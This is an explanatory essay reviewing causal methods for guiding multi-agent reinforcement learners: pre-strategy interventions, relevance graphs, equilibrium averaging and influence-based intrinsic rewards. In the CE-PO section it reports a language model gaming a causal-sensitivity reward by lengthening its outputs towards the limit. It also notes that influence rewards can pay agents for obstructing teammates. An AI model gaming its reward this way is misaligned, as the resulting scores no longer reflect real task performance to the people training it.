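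In the main text's diagrams for games with several time steps, each agent instead has an individual utility, which feeds into a team utility as that agent's contribution to the reward. If the targeted agent's contribution depended only on its own behaviour, it would not rely on the others. But these diagrams conflict with the paper's appendix on team games, where all the agents share $U_{task}$, and with the paper's own rule that a utility node can't be the parent of another node. Liu and colleagues cite a result that lets each agent's utility be an equal share of the team reward, but an equal share still depends on what every agent does.

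In a separate appendix's diagrams of the method as implemented, the secondary outcome is an intrinsic reward with an arrow into $U_h$, and both this reward and the new input have arrows into the targeted agent's decision. Liu and colleagues write that this version keeps the game solvable. However, the added arrows all concern the targeted agent, and none removes the effect of $D_a$ on the task reward.

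When two agents share a task reward and move simultaneously, any reliance between them through the task is mutual. Each relies on the other if some part of the reward depends on both agents' actions. Otherwise neither does, and there is nothing to coordinate. To make only one agent rely on the other, the designer has to change something else.

One possibility is to reward the targeted agent only for the secondary outcome, and to define that outcome so that the other agents can't affect it. A reward for being close to a fixed landmark would meet this condition, but a reward for being close to whichever landmark is farthest from the agent's teammates wouldn't, because it changes when they move. With either reward, the targeted agent would have no reason to do its share of the task.

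Another possibility is to commit the targeted agent to a fixed rule. The earlier method in *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this by replacing the agent's rule outright. In one example, a robot and a person can take out the rubbish together and get 2 each, or the robot can cook while the person hires outside help, for 1 each. Both outcomes are equilibria. If the designer fixes the robot's rule so that it always collaborates, the person gets 2 by joining in and 1 by hiring help, so they join in. The robot's rule no longer responds to the person's, which removes the arrow back to the robot. The 2025 method doesn't break the cycle in this way, because it leaves the agent to learn its own rule.

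The designer can also make the reward for the secondary outcome so large that the targeted agent's best choice no longer depends on the other agent. Suppose company A receives a bonus $b$ for choosing space. A then gets $9 + b$ from space and 6 from speed if B chooses space, or $3 + b$ and 5 if B chooses speed. With any bonus above 2, space is always better for A, so A can ignore B's decision rule while B adapts to A. With a bonus of 1, A's best choice still depends on B's, but A now prefers space whenever B chooses it with a probability above 0.2, rather than 0.4. The relevance graph is the same in all these cases because it doesn't account for the size of the payoffs.

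Liu and colleagues' solvability argument therefore doesn't cover a targeted agent that keeps its share of the task reward, at least when the agents move simultaneously. Guiding one agent may still help separate learners, because a partner with a strong preference is easier to predict and adapt to. If their scores improved, this predictability would explain it as well as the absence of a cycle would. Liu and colleagues also outline a training scheme that follows the graph, in which the targeted agent updates its policy first and the others then update theirs together, but they leave it for future work.

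### Criteria for picking the agent

In all of the main experiments, Liu and colleagues picked the targeted agent by hand and kept it fixed. They say this allows a controlled test and that a human operator might well choose the same way in practice. They leave a systematic criterion for choosing agents, including how many to target, to future research.

The relevance graph can rule out some candidates. If no other agent's decision relies on a candidate's rule, changing that rule gives no other agent a reason to change policy. In the patio example, a change in Alice's rule for poisoning the tree may make it sick and so lead Bob to call a doctor, but his rule for when to call one stays the same. A change in Bob's rule can alter both of Alice's rules. On the road, owners rely on the neighbour across from them and the one to the south, so a new rule for an owner at the southern end can change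 other owners' rules all the way up the road. A new rule for an owner at the northern end changes what the owners further south see, but gives only the owner across the road a reason to change rules.

In a team where every agent's reward depends on every agent's actions, each agent relies on all the others, so the designer can't rank them from the graph and needs to measure how strong each agent's influence is. Liu and colleagues suggest empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to its own later observations. A robot that can reliably reach any of four distinguishable positions has an empowerment of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and a robot that is boxed in has an empowerment of zero.

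This measures an agent's control over what it will observe, so a robot alone in an empty corner of the warehouse could score highly without affecting its teammates. Ability alone may also be a poor guide. In Liu and colleagues' one test with unequal agents, guiding a normal-speed agent gave slightly better team results than guiding one five times as fast. A measure of influence between agents would be closer to what the designer needs. Yu, Cong and colleagues' *MAGIC* estimates how much one agent's actions affect another over many steps. It turns the estimate into an intrinsic reward during training, but a designer could also try using it to rank candidates.

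*Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes*, by Zhang and Bareinboim, gives a method for a single decision-maker to choose where to intervene. In their example, a doctor treating alcohol use disorder can prescribe medication, behavioural therapy or both. The algorithm starts from a known causal diagram. In each round, it considers every model that fits the diagram and the data so far, and tries the policy with the highest expected reward under any of them. Results from medication alone can improve the estimates for the other options, because the diagram shows which mechanisms they share. They prove that the average loss per round, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero.

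The method can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If the patient's condition has ten levels and each treatment is a yes-or-no choice, the paper's formula gives $2^{10} + 2^{10} + 2^{20} = 1{,}050{,}624$ deterministic policies, and a standard algorithm would treat each one as a separate option. The method instead reuses data, on the assumption that the mechanisms outside the intervention stay the same. That assumption fails if the treatments are replaced with agents on a team whose members are still learning, because their mechanisms change.

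### Knowing the diagram in advance

Each of these graphical tests is only as reliable as its diagram. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, because they assume that the diagram is complete or that someone can model it precisely, which is difficult in realistic environments.

A single missing arrow can change the conclusion. Suppose noise from Alice's patio would also bother Bob, but the designer left this out. Adding the arrow from the patio to Bob's utility makes his decision rely on Alice's rule for building, since calling or not calling a doctor could influence whether she builds. Alice's patio decision already relied on Bob's rule, so the two decisions now form a cycle and the game can no longer be solved one decision at a time. It is just as easy to include a reliance that does not exist. If Alice can in fact see the tree over the fence, she learns nothing new about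 its health from a doctor's visit, and her patio decision no longer relies on Bob's rule.

Research on learning such diagrams from data is at an early stage. Liu and colleagues cite *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023), which gives an algorithm for identifying decisions and utilities from experiments. The algorithm relies on the idea that an agent, unlike an ordinary mechanism, would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. The experimenter must therefore be able to alter those consequences and observe the response, which may be easy in a simulator but isn't on a public road.

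Liu and colleagues also cite Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved in 2024 that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. But the model is implicit in the agent's behaviour and the theorem concerns a single decision-maker, so the theorem doesn't give the designer of a team a diagram on which to run the s-reachability test.

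The implementation contains a graph that the agent can learn. A neural network links features of the targeted agent's observation, such as the positions of agents and landmarks. The designer can specify these links or leave them to training, which adjusts them to increase reward but doesn't ensure that they are causal. This graph differs from the relevance graph, which links the agents' decisions.

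## Defining the causal effect and calculating it

Once the designer has picked an agent to act on, they need a measure of how much an intervention on it would achieve. For a single agent, the causal effect of a policy $\pi$ on an outcome is

$$\Delta(\pi) = P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\pi)) - P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\pi_0)),$$

where $\pi_0$ is a baseline, such as the policy the agent follows now. If a robot keeps the fire door clear on 30 per cent of shifts under its present policy, and would do so on 70 per cent under a new one, the new policy's effect is 0.4. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as a return, one subtracts averages instead of probabilities.

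The baseline is the same for every new policy the designer considers, so subtracting it lowers all their scores equally. The policy with the largest effect is also the one that makes the outcome most probable. For a single agent that learns from its own attempts, maximising the causal effect is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with that outcome as the goal.

This also holds for two outcomes. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, consider a yes-or-no action, such as showing a customer a clickbait advert, that affects both clicks now and revenue later. Let $\tau_s(x)$ and $\tau_y(x)$ be the action's effects on the short-term and long-term outcomes for a person with characteristics $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be 1 if the policy takes the action for that person and 0 if not. If the long-term outcome has weight $\lambda$, the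 policy's total value is

$$E\big[\pi(X)\{\tau_s(X) + \lambda\,\tau_y(X)\}\big] + E\big[S(0) + \lambda\,Y(0)\big],$$

where $S(0)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes without the action. The second expectation doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy takes the action whenever $\tau_s(x) + \lambda\,\tau_y(x)$ is positive. If clickbait raises a customer's short-term value by 3 and lowers the long-term value by 2, the policy should show it when $\lambda = 1$ but not when $\lambda = 2$. For an action that costs $c$, Wu and colleagues give $c$ as the threshold in place of zero. But their definitions subtract the cost from both outcomes, so the threshold should be $(1+\lambda)c$.

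### What the causal view adds

The distinction between observing and intervening matters when the designer has to learn from records of somebody else's decisions. Suppose an older agent has made thousands of deliveries, half of them easy and half hard, using either method $a$ or method $b$ for each.

| | Older agent chose $a$ | Success with $a$ | Success with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
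| **Hard** | 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Method $b$ is better by 0.1 on both kinds of delivery. But somebody who only compared the overall success rates in the log would find

$$P(\text{success} \mid a) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74,$$
$$P(\text{success} \mid b) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36.$$

Method $a$ has the higher rate because the older agent mostly used it for easy deliveries. Difficulty is a confounder, a variable that affects both the action and the outcome. If the designer imposes one method on every delivery, difficulty no longer affects the choice, and each method faces an equal mix of easy and hard cases:

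$$P(\text{success} \mid do(a)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$
$$P(\text{success} \mid do(b)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6.$$

Both calculations use the same success rates for each level of delivery difficulty but weight them differently. The observed rate weights them by how often each difficulty occurred with that method, and the interventional rate weights them by how often each difficulty occurs overall. The older agent succeeded in 55 per cent of its deliveries, so with its policy as the baseline, always using $b$ has an effect of 0.05 and always using $a$ has an effect of −0.05.

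If the log doesn't record difficulty, nobody can make this correction. The older agent used $a$ for half of its deliveries, and its successes with $a$ made up 37 per cent of all deliveries. We don't know how $a$ would have done in the other half, so its success rate under intervention could be anything from 0.37 to 0.87. The range for $b$ is 0.18 to 0.68. The ranges overlap, and a longer log of the same kind would not narrow them.

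Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the recorded characteristics include every confounder. They also assume that each kind of person had some chance of getting either option. If the older agent had used $a$ for every easy delivery, its log would contain no evidence about how well $b$ works on easy deliveries. When both assumptions hold, we can also correct the log by dividing each group's successes with a method by the probability that the older agent would choose that method for that group. Easy deliveries that succeeded with $a$ make up 36 per cent of the log and hard ones 1 per cent, which gives $0.36/0.9 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.5$, as before. Wu and colleagues combine this weighting with a prediction of each outcome. For the short-term outcome, the estimate is still accurate in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are wrong, but not both.

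An agent that tries both methods itself, without regard to difficulty, sees success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 directly. Bareinboim and colleagues call this online learning, as opposed to off-policy learning from another agent's data. Liu and colleagues train their agents online in simulators, so they don't have to worry about a misleading log. A designer who used traffic records to estimate the effect of slowing one car down could be misled, since drivers often slow down because the road is already congested.

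The designer can also use causal effects to compare interventions at different points in the system, which Bareinboim and colleagues treat as a separate learning task. Suppose that better packaging could make every delivery easy. The older agent's unchanged policy would then succeed in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 81$ per cent of cases, an effect of 0.26, which is about five times the effect of switching every delivery to $b$.

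These calculations assume that the success rates in the table stay the same when the policy changes. That assumption can fail if a delivery's success depends partly on another agent that adapts.

### Adding an input to the targeted agent

Liu and colleagues intervene by adding a variable to the influence diagram. This variable, the pre-decision $D_{pre}$, has an arrow into the targeted agent's decision $D_h$. Assigning it a strategy, the pre-strategy $\sigma_{pre}$, is the pre-strategy intervention. The pre-policy $\delta_{pre}$ is the rule that determines the pre-strategy:

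$$\delta_{pre} : dom(Pa(D_h)) \times \mathcal{Z} \to \Delta(dom(\sigma_{pre})).$$

Here $dom(Pa(D_h))$ contains everything the agent might observe before it decides, and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the possible guidance signals, each representing a secondary outcome. The set of probability distributions over the available pre-strategies is $\Delta$. The pre-policy takes an observation and a guidance signal and returns a distribution over pre-strategies.

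In the corridor, robot A might observe another robot approaching while the guidance signal stands for a clear fire door. The pre-policy could then output a number close to 1, meaning "keep left". When the corridor is empty, it could output 0.5, which favours neither side. A's own policy receives this number along with its sensor readings and chooses the action. The definition does not require A to take the number into account.

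If the input doesn't change anyone's payoffs, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because A can ignore the input and the other agents then have no reason to change. In the warehouse, both companies could keep choosing speed (SS) however strongly the input favoured space. The input can still affect which equilibrium they reach, by changing what A tries during training or its estimate of how valuable space is. To eliminate SS, the designer would have to change A's payoffs or fix its rule.

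### Averaging over equilibria

The effect of a pre-strategy intervention therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents would reach with it and without it. Liu and colleagues define the effect as

$$\Delta_{CE}^{\sigma_{pre}}(U_{tot}=u^*) = \int_{\hat\sigma \in \mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{I}}} P_{\mathcal{M}[\hat\sigma]}(U_{tot}=u^*)\,P(\hat\sigma)\,d\hat\sigma \;-\; \int_{\hat\sigma \in \mathcal{N}} P_{\mathcal{M}[\hat\sigma]}(U_{tot}=u^*)\,P(\hat\sigma)\,d\hat\sigma.$$

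The symbols have the following meanings.

- $u^*$ is the total utility that the designer wants. In the warehouse it could be joint earnings of 18, which the companies get only when both choose space (OO).
- $\hat\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium, which gives a policy for every agent.
- $P_{\mathcal{M}[\hat\sigma]}(U_{tot}=u^*)$ is the probability of getting $u^*$ when the agents play that equilibrium. It is 1 for OO, 0 for SS and 0.16 for the mixed equilibrium, in which each company chooses space with probability 0.4.
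- $P(\hat\sigma)$ is the probability that the agents play that equilibrium and not another.
- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of all equilibria without the intervention, and $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{I}}$ is the smaller set that remains possible with it, including the one the designer prefers.

When there are finitely many equilibria, each integral is a sum.

Taken literally, this formula never gives a positive effect, because it uses the same probabilities $P(\hat\sigma)$ in both integrals and the integral with the intervention covers fewer equilibria. Suppose OO and SS each have probability 0.5 and the intervention leaves only OO. The formula then gives $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, although the intervention has made OO certain. The probabilities of the remaining equilibria have to be rescaled to add up to 1. In this example, the effect is then $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

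Liu and colleagues' next equation avoids the problem by letting the probabilities depend on the intervention:

$$P(U_{tot}=u^* \mid do(\sigma_{pre})) = \sum_{\hat\sigma} P_{\mathcal{M}[\hat\sigma]}(U_{tot}=u^*)\,P(\hat\sigma \mid do(\sigma_{pre})).$$

The new factor, $P(\hat\sigma \mid do(\sigma_{pre}))$, is the probability that the agents end up with the policies $\hat\sigma$ when the designer applies the pre-strategy. Liu and colleagues let it cover every combination of policies, including non-equilibria. They leave out the baseline because it is constant.

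The effect is simplest to calculate when the designer commits company A to space and company B adapts. The probability of OO is then 1, so the effect is 1 minus the probability beforehand. The table gives the effect under three assumptions about what the companies would otherwise have done. It also gives the effect if B's policy is frozen, and the increase in average joint earnings if B adapts.

| Equilibria without the intervention | P(OO) beforehand | Effect if B adapts | Effect if B is frozen | Increase in joint earnings |
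|---|---|---|---|---|
| OO and SS equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.0 |
| OO, SS and mixed equally likely | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 5.1 |
| SS 90%, OO 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 7.2 |

If B is frozen, committing A to space produces OO only when B was going to choose space anyway. Most or all of the effect therefore comes from B's response.

A weaker intervention can have a negative effect. If OO and SS were equally likely beforehand, a rule that makes A choose space with probability 0.7 leads B to switch to space, so the effect is $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. With a probability of 0.3, B chooses speed and the companies never reach OO, so the effect is −0.5.

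Liu and colleagues define $P(\hat\sigma)$ as the joint probability that each agent plays its part in the equilibrium, but they don't explain how to obtain it. A designer with a simulator could train the companies 200 times from random starting points, without intervening, and count how often they reach each outcome. If they reached SS in 180 runs and OO in 20, the last row of the table would apply. These frequencies would depend on the learning algorithm and the starting points, so a designer who changed either would have to repeat the runs.

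Giving each equilibrium the same probability is simpler but has little to justify it. The mixed equilibrium is a tipping point, and companies that learn from their payoffs are unlikely to stay there, so a probability of one third is probably too high for it.

The assumed probabilities change the size of the effect but not which intervention is best here, because committing A to space makes OO certain and no intervention can do better. The size still matters if intervening is expensive. An intervention that costs the equivalent of 5 in joint earnings is worth making if the companies would otherwise be in SS 90 per cent of the time, but not if OO and SS are equally likely.

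The probabilities can also affect the choice of intervention when more than one equilibrium remains. Giving A a bonus of 1 for choosing space leaves both OO and SS possible. Suppose the alternative is the rule that makes A choose space with probability 0.7. If the companies reach OO 90 per cent of the time without intervention, the bonus is likely to be better, since it makes space more attractive without forcing A to choose speed in 30 per cent of plays. If they reach OO only 10 per cent of the time, the rule is probably better, unless the small bonus has a very large effect on learning.

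### Hitting a target or raising the average

The definition uses the probability of one particular total utility, $u^*$. For training, Liu and colleagues replace this with the sum of the total utility over an episode, and the agents learn to maximise its average. The two objectives can lead to different policies. For example, if one policy gives a total utility of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and another always gives 9, the first is more likely to reach a $u^*$ of 10, but the second has the higher average.

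| Policy | P(total = 10) | P(total ≥ 9) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

With a target of exactly 10, the gamble has a larger causal effect than the steady policy, even though the steady policy has a higher average and a higher probability of reaching at least 9.

The two objectives agree when the total can take only two values. If it is either $u^*$ or some lower value $u_0$, the average is

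$$u_0 + (u^* - u_0)\,P(U_{tot} = u^*),$$

which rises whenever the probability does. They also agree on a policy that always achieves $u^*$, provided that $u^*$ is the highest total possible. But training usually has to compare policies that fall short of this. In the warehouse, a pair that reached OO in 10 per cent of plays and failed to match in the rest would earn 9.9 on average, less than the 10 from always choosing speed. Its probability of hitting 18 would nevertheless be higher.

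Training on the average is more practical than training on the probability of hitting a chosen value. In one of Liu and colleagues' test environments, the targeted agent's secondary reward is the negative of its distance from a landmark. Distance varies continuously, so the total for an episode will hardly ever equal a value chosen in advance. The probability of hitting the target would be zero or close to it for nearly every policy, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. A threshold such as "at least 9" is easier to reach, but progress below it would not count.

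However, the average can be high even when the agents fail to produce the secondary outcome. Suppose the task is worth up to 10 and the secondary outcome up to 1. A total of 11 is possible only when the agents achieve both in full, so $P(U_{tot}=11)$ is the probability that they reach the composite goal. An average of 10 could come from always completing the task but never producing the secondary outcome, or from always producing the secondary outcome but losing a tenth of the task reward. A designer who trains on the average should therefore record the two returns separately. The argument that a best intervention exists is about the probability, so the average would need its own version.

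### Rewards for other causal effects

In Liu and colleagues' formula, the outcome is the total utility, so an intervention with a large positive effect helps by definition. Several other methods reward an agent for its effect on something else, such as what its teammates do. These methods usually measure only the size of the effect, and an agent can have a large effect by helping or by getting in the way.

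An early example comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They give an agent $k$ an extra reward for influencing the next action of each other agent $j$:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\Big\|\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\Big].$$

The distribution $p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)$ gives the probability of each action agent $j$ could take, given what $j$ can see, $s^j$, and the action agent $k$ actually took, $a^k$. To get $p(a^j \mid s^j)$, one replaces $a^k$ with other actions $k$ could have taken, works out $j$'s response to each, and averages the responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are.

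Suppose $k$ moves or stays with equal probability, and $j$ turns right 90 per cent of the time if $k$ moves and 10 per cent if it stays. On average, $j$ turns right half the time. The reward to $k$ for either action is then $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits. If $j$ ignored $k$, the reward would be zero. The average of this reward over many situations is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reveals about the other.

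Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. With five random seeds per setting, groups with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more than groups that could see each other's actions but received no such reward. In one game, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A teammate could therefore tell from its movements that there was an apple outside the teammate's own field of view.

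The formula gives the same 0.53 bits whether turning right leads $j$ to an apple or to a dead end. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that influence through messages avoids this, since the listener learns only from the game's reward and can ignore messages that don't help. In one game, the best setting was to train the message-sending part of the network on influence alone.

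LAIES, a method from 2023, addresses agents that do too little. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (2023), LAIES defines a fully lazy agent or team by the causal effect of agents' actions on external states. A robot that drives back and forth without moving any stock would be lazy by this definition. LAIES has one reward for individual diligence and another for collaborative diligence. The collaborative part needs access to all the agents' actions during training. For this reason, Liu and colleagues, who use LAIES as a baseline, implemented only the individual part, so their comparison doesn't test the complete method.

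MAGIC (2026), by Yu and colleagues, adds a check on whether the influence is useful. At a given moment, it keeps the situation and the other agents' actions fixed and replaces agent $i$'s action with each of $K$ alternatives, normally 64. A learned model then predicts the next few steps for the real action and for each alternative, with all the agents following their current policies after the first step. The effect score is

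$$\text{effect}_i = \frac{1}{K(N-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x_{j,h},\, x^{(k)}_{j,h}\big).$$

Here $x_{j,h}$ is the predicted state of teammate $j$ at step $h$ after the real action, and $x^{(k)}_{j,h}$ is its predicted state at the same step after alternative $k$. The score averages the distance between these states over the alternatives and the $N-1$ teammates, then sums these averages over $H$ steps with weights $w_h$. Looking several steps ahead matters when, for example, a robot gives way and its teammate benefits only later.

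Yu and colleagues rescale this score and multiply it by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate opens further when the team's last step went better than expected, as measured by

$$A(t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $V(s)$ is the return expected from state $s$. If the step brings no reward, the expected return rises from 5 to 7 and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $A = 0.9 \times 7 - 5 = 1.3$. All the agents share the same gate, so it can't tell who was responsible. If one agent blocks a second while a third catches the prey, the first could get a reward for its effect on the second.

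Yu and colleagues compared MAGIC with SCIC, an earlier method that rewards influence one step ahead, using five random seeds. On three tasks in which agents move around a plane, MAGIC's final return was 26.9 per cent higher on average, relative to the magnitude of SCIC's. On six combat maps from the game StarCraft, MAGIC's average win rate was 86.0 per cent and SCIC's was 78.1 per cent, a relative gain of 10.1 per cent. In a pursuit task, removing MAGIC's gate lowered the return from 57.6 to 47.3, and looking only one step ahead lowered it to 41.8. Both parts therefore seem to contribute, and looking further ahead contributes more in this task.

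The results also depended on how well the model predicted effects. On three StarCraft maps, the win rate was 88.8 per cent when MAGIC looked three steps ahead, 74.7 at eight steps and 68.2 at ten, compared with 75.6 for the same learning algorithm without any influence reward. At ten steps, the model was no better than chance at telling actions with large effects from actions with small ones, so the influence reward was noise.

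Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TMAE*, estimate the effect of parts of the environment's state on a rarely given reward, and use it to direct the agents' exploration towards the parts that matter most. Liu and colleagues' method instead uses a different effect as the objective itself.

*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Its method, CE-PO, rewards a model for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to lead to them. Wang, Huang and colleagues want the prompt to influence the written reasoning, and both to influence the answer. They measure influence by calculating how much a tiny change in the numerical representation of one piece of text would change the probability of a later piece. They do this from prompt to reasoning, from reasoning to answer, and from prompt directly to answer.

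The raw measurements were easy to exploit. When Wang and colleagues used them as a reward, the model's outputs grew until they approached the length limit. They therefore shuffle the words of the earlier text, measure the sensitivity that persists, and subtract this component from the original measurement. The link's score $S$ is the share of the remaining sensitivity that lies in its strongest direction, so it ranges from 0 to 1. $S$ measures how concentrated the influence is, so a weak influence can score as highly as a strong one. For example, making all the sensitivities ten times smaller would leave $S$ unchanged.

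CE-PO combines the scores with a measure of accuracy, $r$, by a power mean:

$$R_p = \big(w_0\,r^p + w_1 S_1^p + w_2 S_2^p + w_3 S_3^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, this is an ordinary weighted average, like the sums in Liu and colleagues' composite goal. With a lower $p$, a high score on one measure compensates less for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues normally give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and each link 0.1, with $p = 0.2$. If accuracy is 0.9 and each link scores 0.3, the reward is about 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the weighted average. In a test with one 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 50.7 per cent with $p = 0.2$ and 46.2 per cent with $p = 1$.

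Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.49 percentage points over baselines and a maximum of 9.58, across five models and four sets of reasoning questions. The maximum is the improvement over a model that had no further training. The better version of CE-PO scored between 2.2 and 8.2 points higher than the better of two versions trained on accuracy alone, depending on the model.

With accuracy weighted at 0.8, leaving out any one of the three links reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average to between 27.8 and 32.2 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent before this training. Wang and colleagues suggest that, with a link missing, the model again learned to raise its reward by writing more.

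They also acknowledge that their sensitivities are only a local approximation to a causal effect. As a check, they had another language model label 1,000 outputs as consistent or inconsistent, and all three scores were significantly higher on average for the 371 consistent ones. This is a correlation, and easier questions could produce it by both raising the scores and improving the reasoning, much as easy deliveries made method $a$ look better than $b$.

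## When the composite goal is guaranteed to be attainable

There may be no intervention with the largest causal effect for a designer to find. Every candidate could have a slightly better one, just as there is no largest number below 1. In Proposition 3.4, Liu and colleagues give conditions that guarantee that a best intervention exists.

### What the proposition proves

The proposition has two assumptions. One is that the set of available pre-strategies is compact, which for lists of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its edges. The probabilities from 0 to 1 form a compact set, but the probabilities strictly above 0.4 do not, because 0.4 is missing. If the input to the targeted agent could be any real number, the set would be unbounded and therefore not compact.

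The other assumption concerns $f(\sigma)$, the probability of reaching the desired total $u^*$ under pre-strategy $\sigma$. It must be upper semicontinuous, meaning that for every $\sigma_0$ in the set,

$$\limsup_{\sigma \to \sigma_0} f(\sigma) \le f(\sigma_0).$$

The function may jump, but at the jump it must take a value at least as high as those it approaches from nearby.

Liu and colleagues conclude that at least one pre-strategy does not lower the probability of $u^*$, and that some pre-strategy maximises the causal effect. For the first claim, the designer can simply do nothing, provided that this is among the available options. For the second, the baseline is constant, so it is enough to maximise $f$:

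1. Since $f$ is bounded above, it has a least upper bound $\gamma$.
2. Take a sequence of pre-strategies whose probabilities approach $\gamma$.
3. Because the set is compact, part of this sequence converges to some pre-strategy $\bar\sigma$ in the set.
4. By upper semicontinuity, $f(\bar\sigma)$ is at least $\gamma$. It can't be more, so $\bar\sigma$ attains the maximum.

This is the extreme value theorem for upper semicontinuous functions. Part of Liu and colleagues' proof shows that $f$ is bounded, which is obvious for a probability but would need to be shown for an average return. The rest of the proof also works for an average return if that average is upper semicontinuous.

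These steps don't depend on having several agents or a secondary outcome, so the conclusion is weak. Suppose that company B's policy is fixed at speed and the designer wants both companies to choose space (OO). The probability of OO is then zero whatever the designer does to company A. A constant function is upper semicontinuous, so the proposition applies, but the maximum effect it guarantees is zero. Even when the maximum is above zero, the desired outcome may be far from certain. The proof also doesn't show how to find the best pre-strategy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding one that induces the preferred equilibrium is often difficult.

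The definition of the effect also assumes that at least one Nash equilibrium exists, because it averages over them. Fox examines games whose agents forget what they have seen or done. Such a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies, where an agent randomises separately at each decision. He solves these games with mixed policies, where an agent draws a complete plan at random before play, and with correlated equilibria, where agents can coordinate through a shared signal. Learning agents often have limited memory, so the problem could arise for them. The formula that Liu and colleagues adapt for training avoids this problem by covering every combination of policies.

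### Jumps and ties

Liu and colleagues defend upper semicontinuity with the example of rock, paper, scissors. If both players choose evenly among the three moves and an intervention makes one of them choose rock slightly less often, the other's probability of choosing paper drops from one third to zero. Because responses can jump in this way, assuming continuity would be unreasonable.

It doesn't show that the probability jumps in the direction the assumption requires. If the intervention makes the first player choose rock slightly more often, and paper and scissors equally less often, paper becomes the other player's only best response. The probability of paper is therefore 1/3 at even play but 1 after any such shift, however small, which violates upper semicontinuity. A best intervention still exists, because any of these shifts achieves the maximum probability of 1. Upper semicontinuity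 is thus sufficient for a maximum to exist, but not necessary.

In the warehouse game, a similar jump can leave the designer with no best intervention. Suppose the designer wants A to work for speed while B organises its space, and adds a secondary reward that only this combination earns, so that the combination has its own total $u^*$. The designer commits A to a rule that chooses space with probability $q$. B knows the rule but doesn't see A's choice. It chooses space if $q$ is above its tipping point of 0.4 and speed if $q$ is below. The designer therefore needs a high $q$ to get B to choose space, but a low $q$ to make A likely to choose speed.

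| Probability $q$ that A chooses space | B's response | Probability of A on speed and B on space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Space | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Space | 0.5 |
| 0.41 | Space | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | Indifferent | 0.6 if B chooses space, 0 if it chooses speed |
| 0.39 | Speed | 0 |

When $q$ is above 0.4, the probability of success is $1 - q$, which increases as $q$ falls. If B chooses space when it is indifferent, the designer should set $q = 0.4$ and will succeed 60 per cent of the time. If B chooses speed when it is indifferent, the probability of success at $q = 0.4$ is zero, and no choice of $q$ is best because any value above 0.4 can be improved by moving it closer to 0.4.

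In theory the loss is tiny, since the designer can get as close to 0.6 as they like. But B may have to learn A's rule by watching it. To distinguish $q = 0.401$ from 0.4 with a margin of two standard errors, B would need to see about 960,000 of A's choices. For $q = 0.5$ it would need about 100, so a designer might accept a success rate of 0.5 to get a reliable response.

Imperfect responses can also restore the maximum. Suppose that B chooses space with probability

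$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5q-2)/0.1}},$$

where $5q - 2$ is B's expected payoff from space minus its expected payoff from speed. B then usually picks the better option but makes mistakes when the two are close. This probability changes smoothly with $q$, so the designer's chance of success does too, and it peaks at about 0.515 when $q$ is about 0.465. Learning agents commonly choose with some randomness while they explore, which is a better reason to accept Liu and colleagues' assumption than the one they give. It doesn't settle the matter, because a small change in the intervention could still tip training from one equilibrium to another.

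### Selecting an equilibrium or committing an agent

The combination of A on speed and B on space is not an equilibrium of the warehouse game, because A would earn 9 instead of 6 by switching to space, and B would earn 5 instead of 3 by switching to speed. The designer can produce this combination only by imposing a rule on A that A would not choose for itself, and keeping it in force.

Selecting an equilibrium is different because the agents then have no reason to leave it. It is also more limited, because only the mixed equilibrium of the original game ever puts A on speed and B on space, and it does so with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$.

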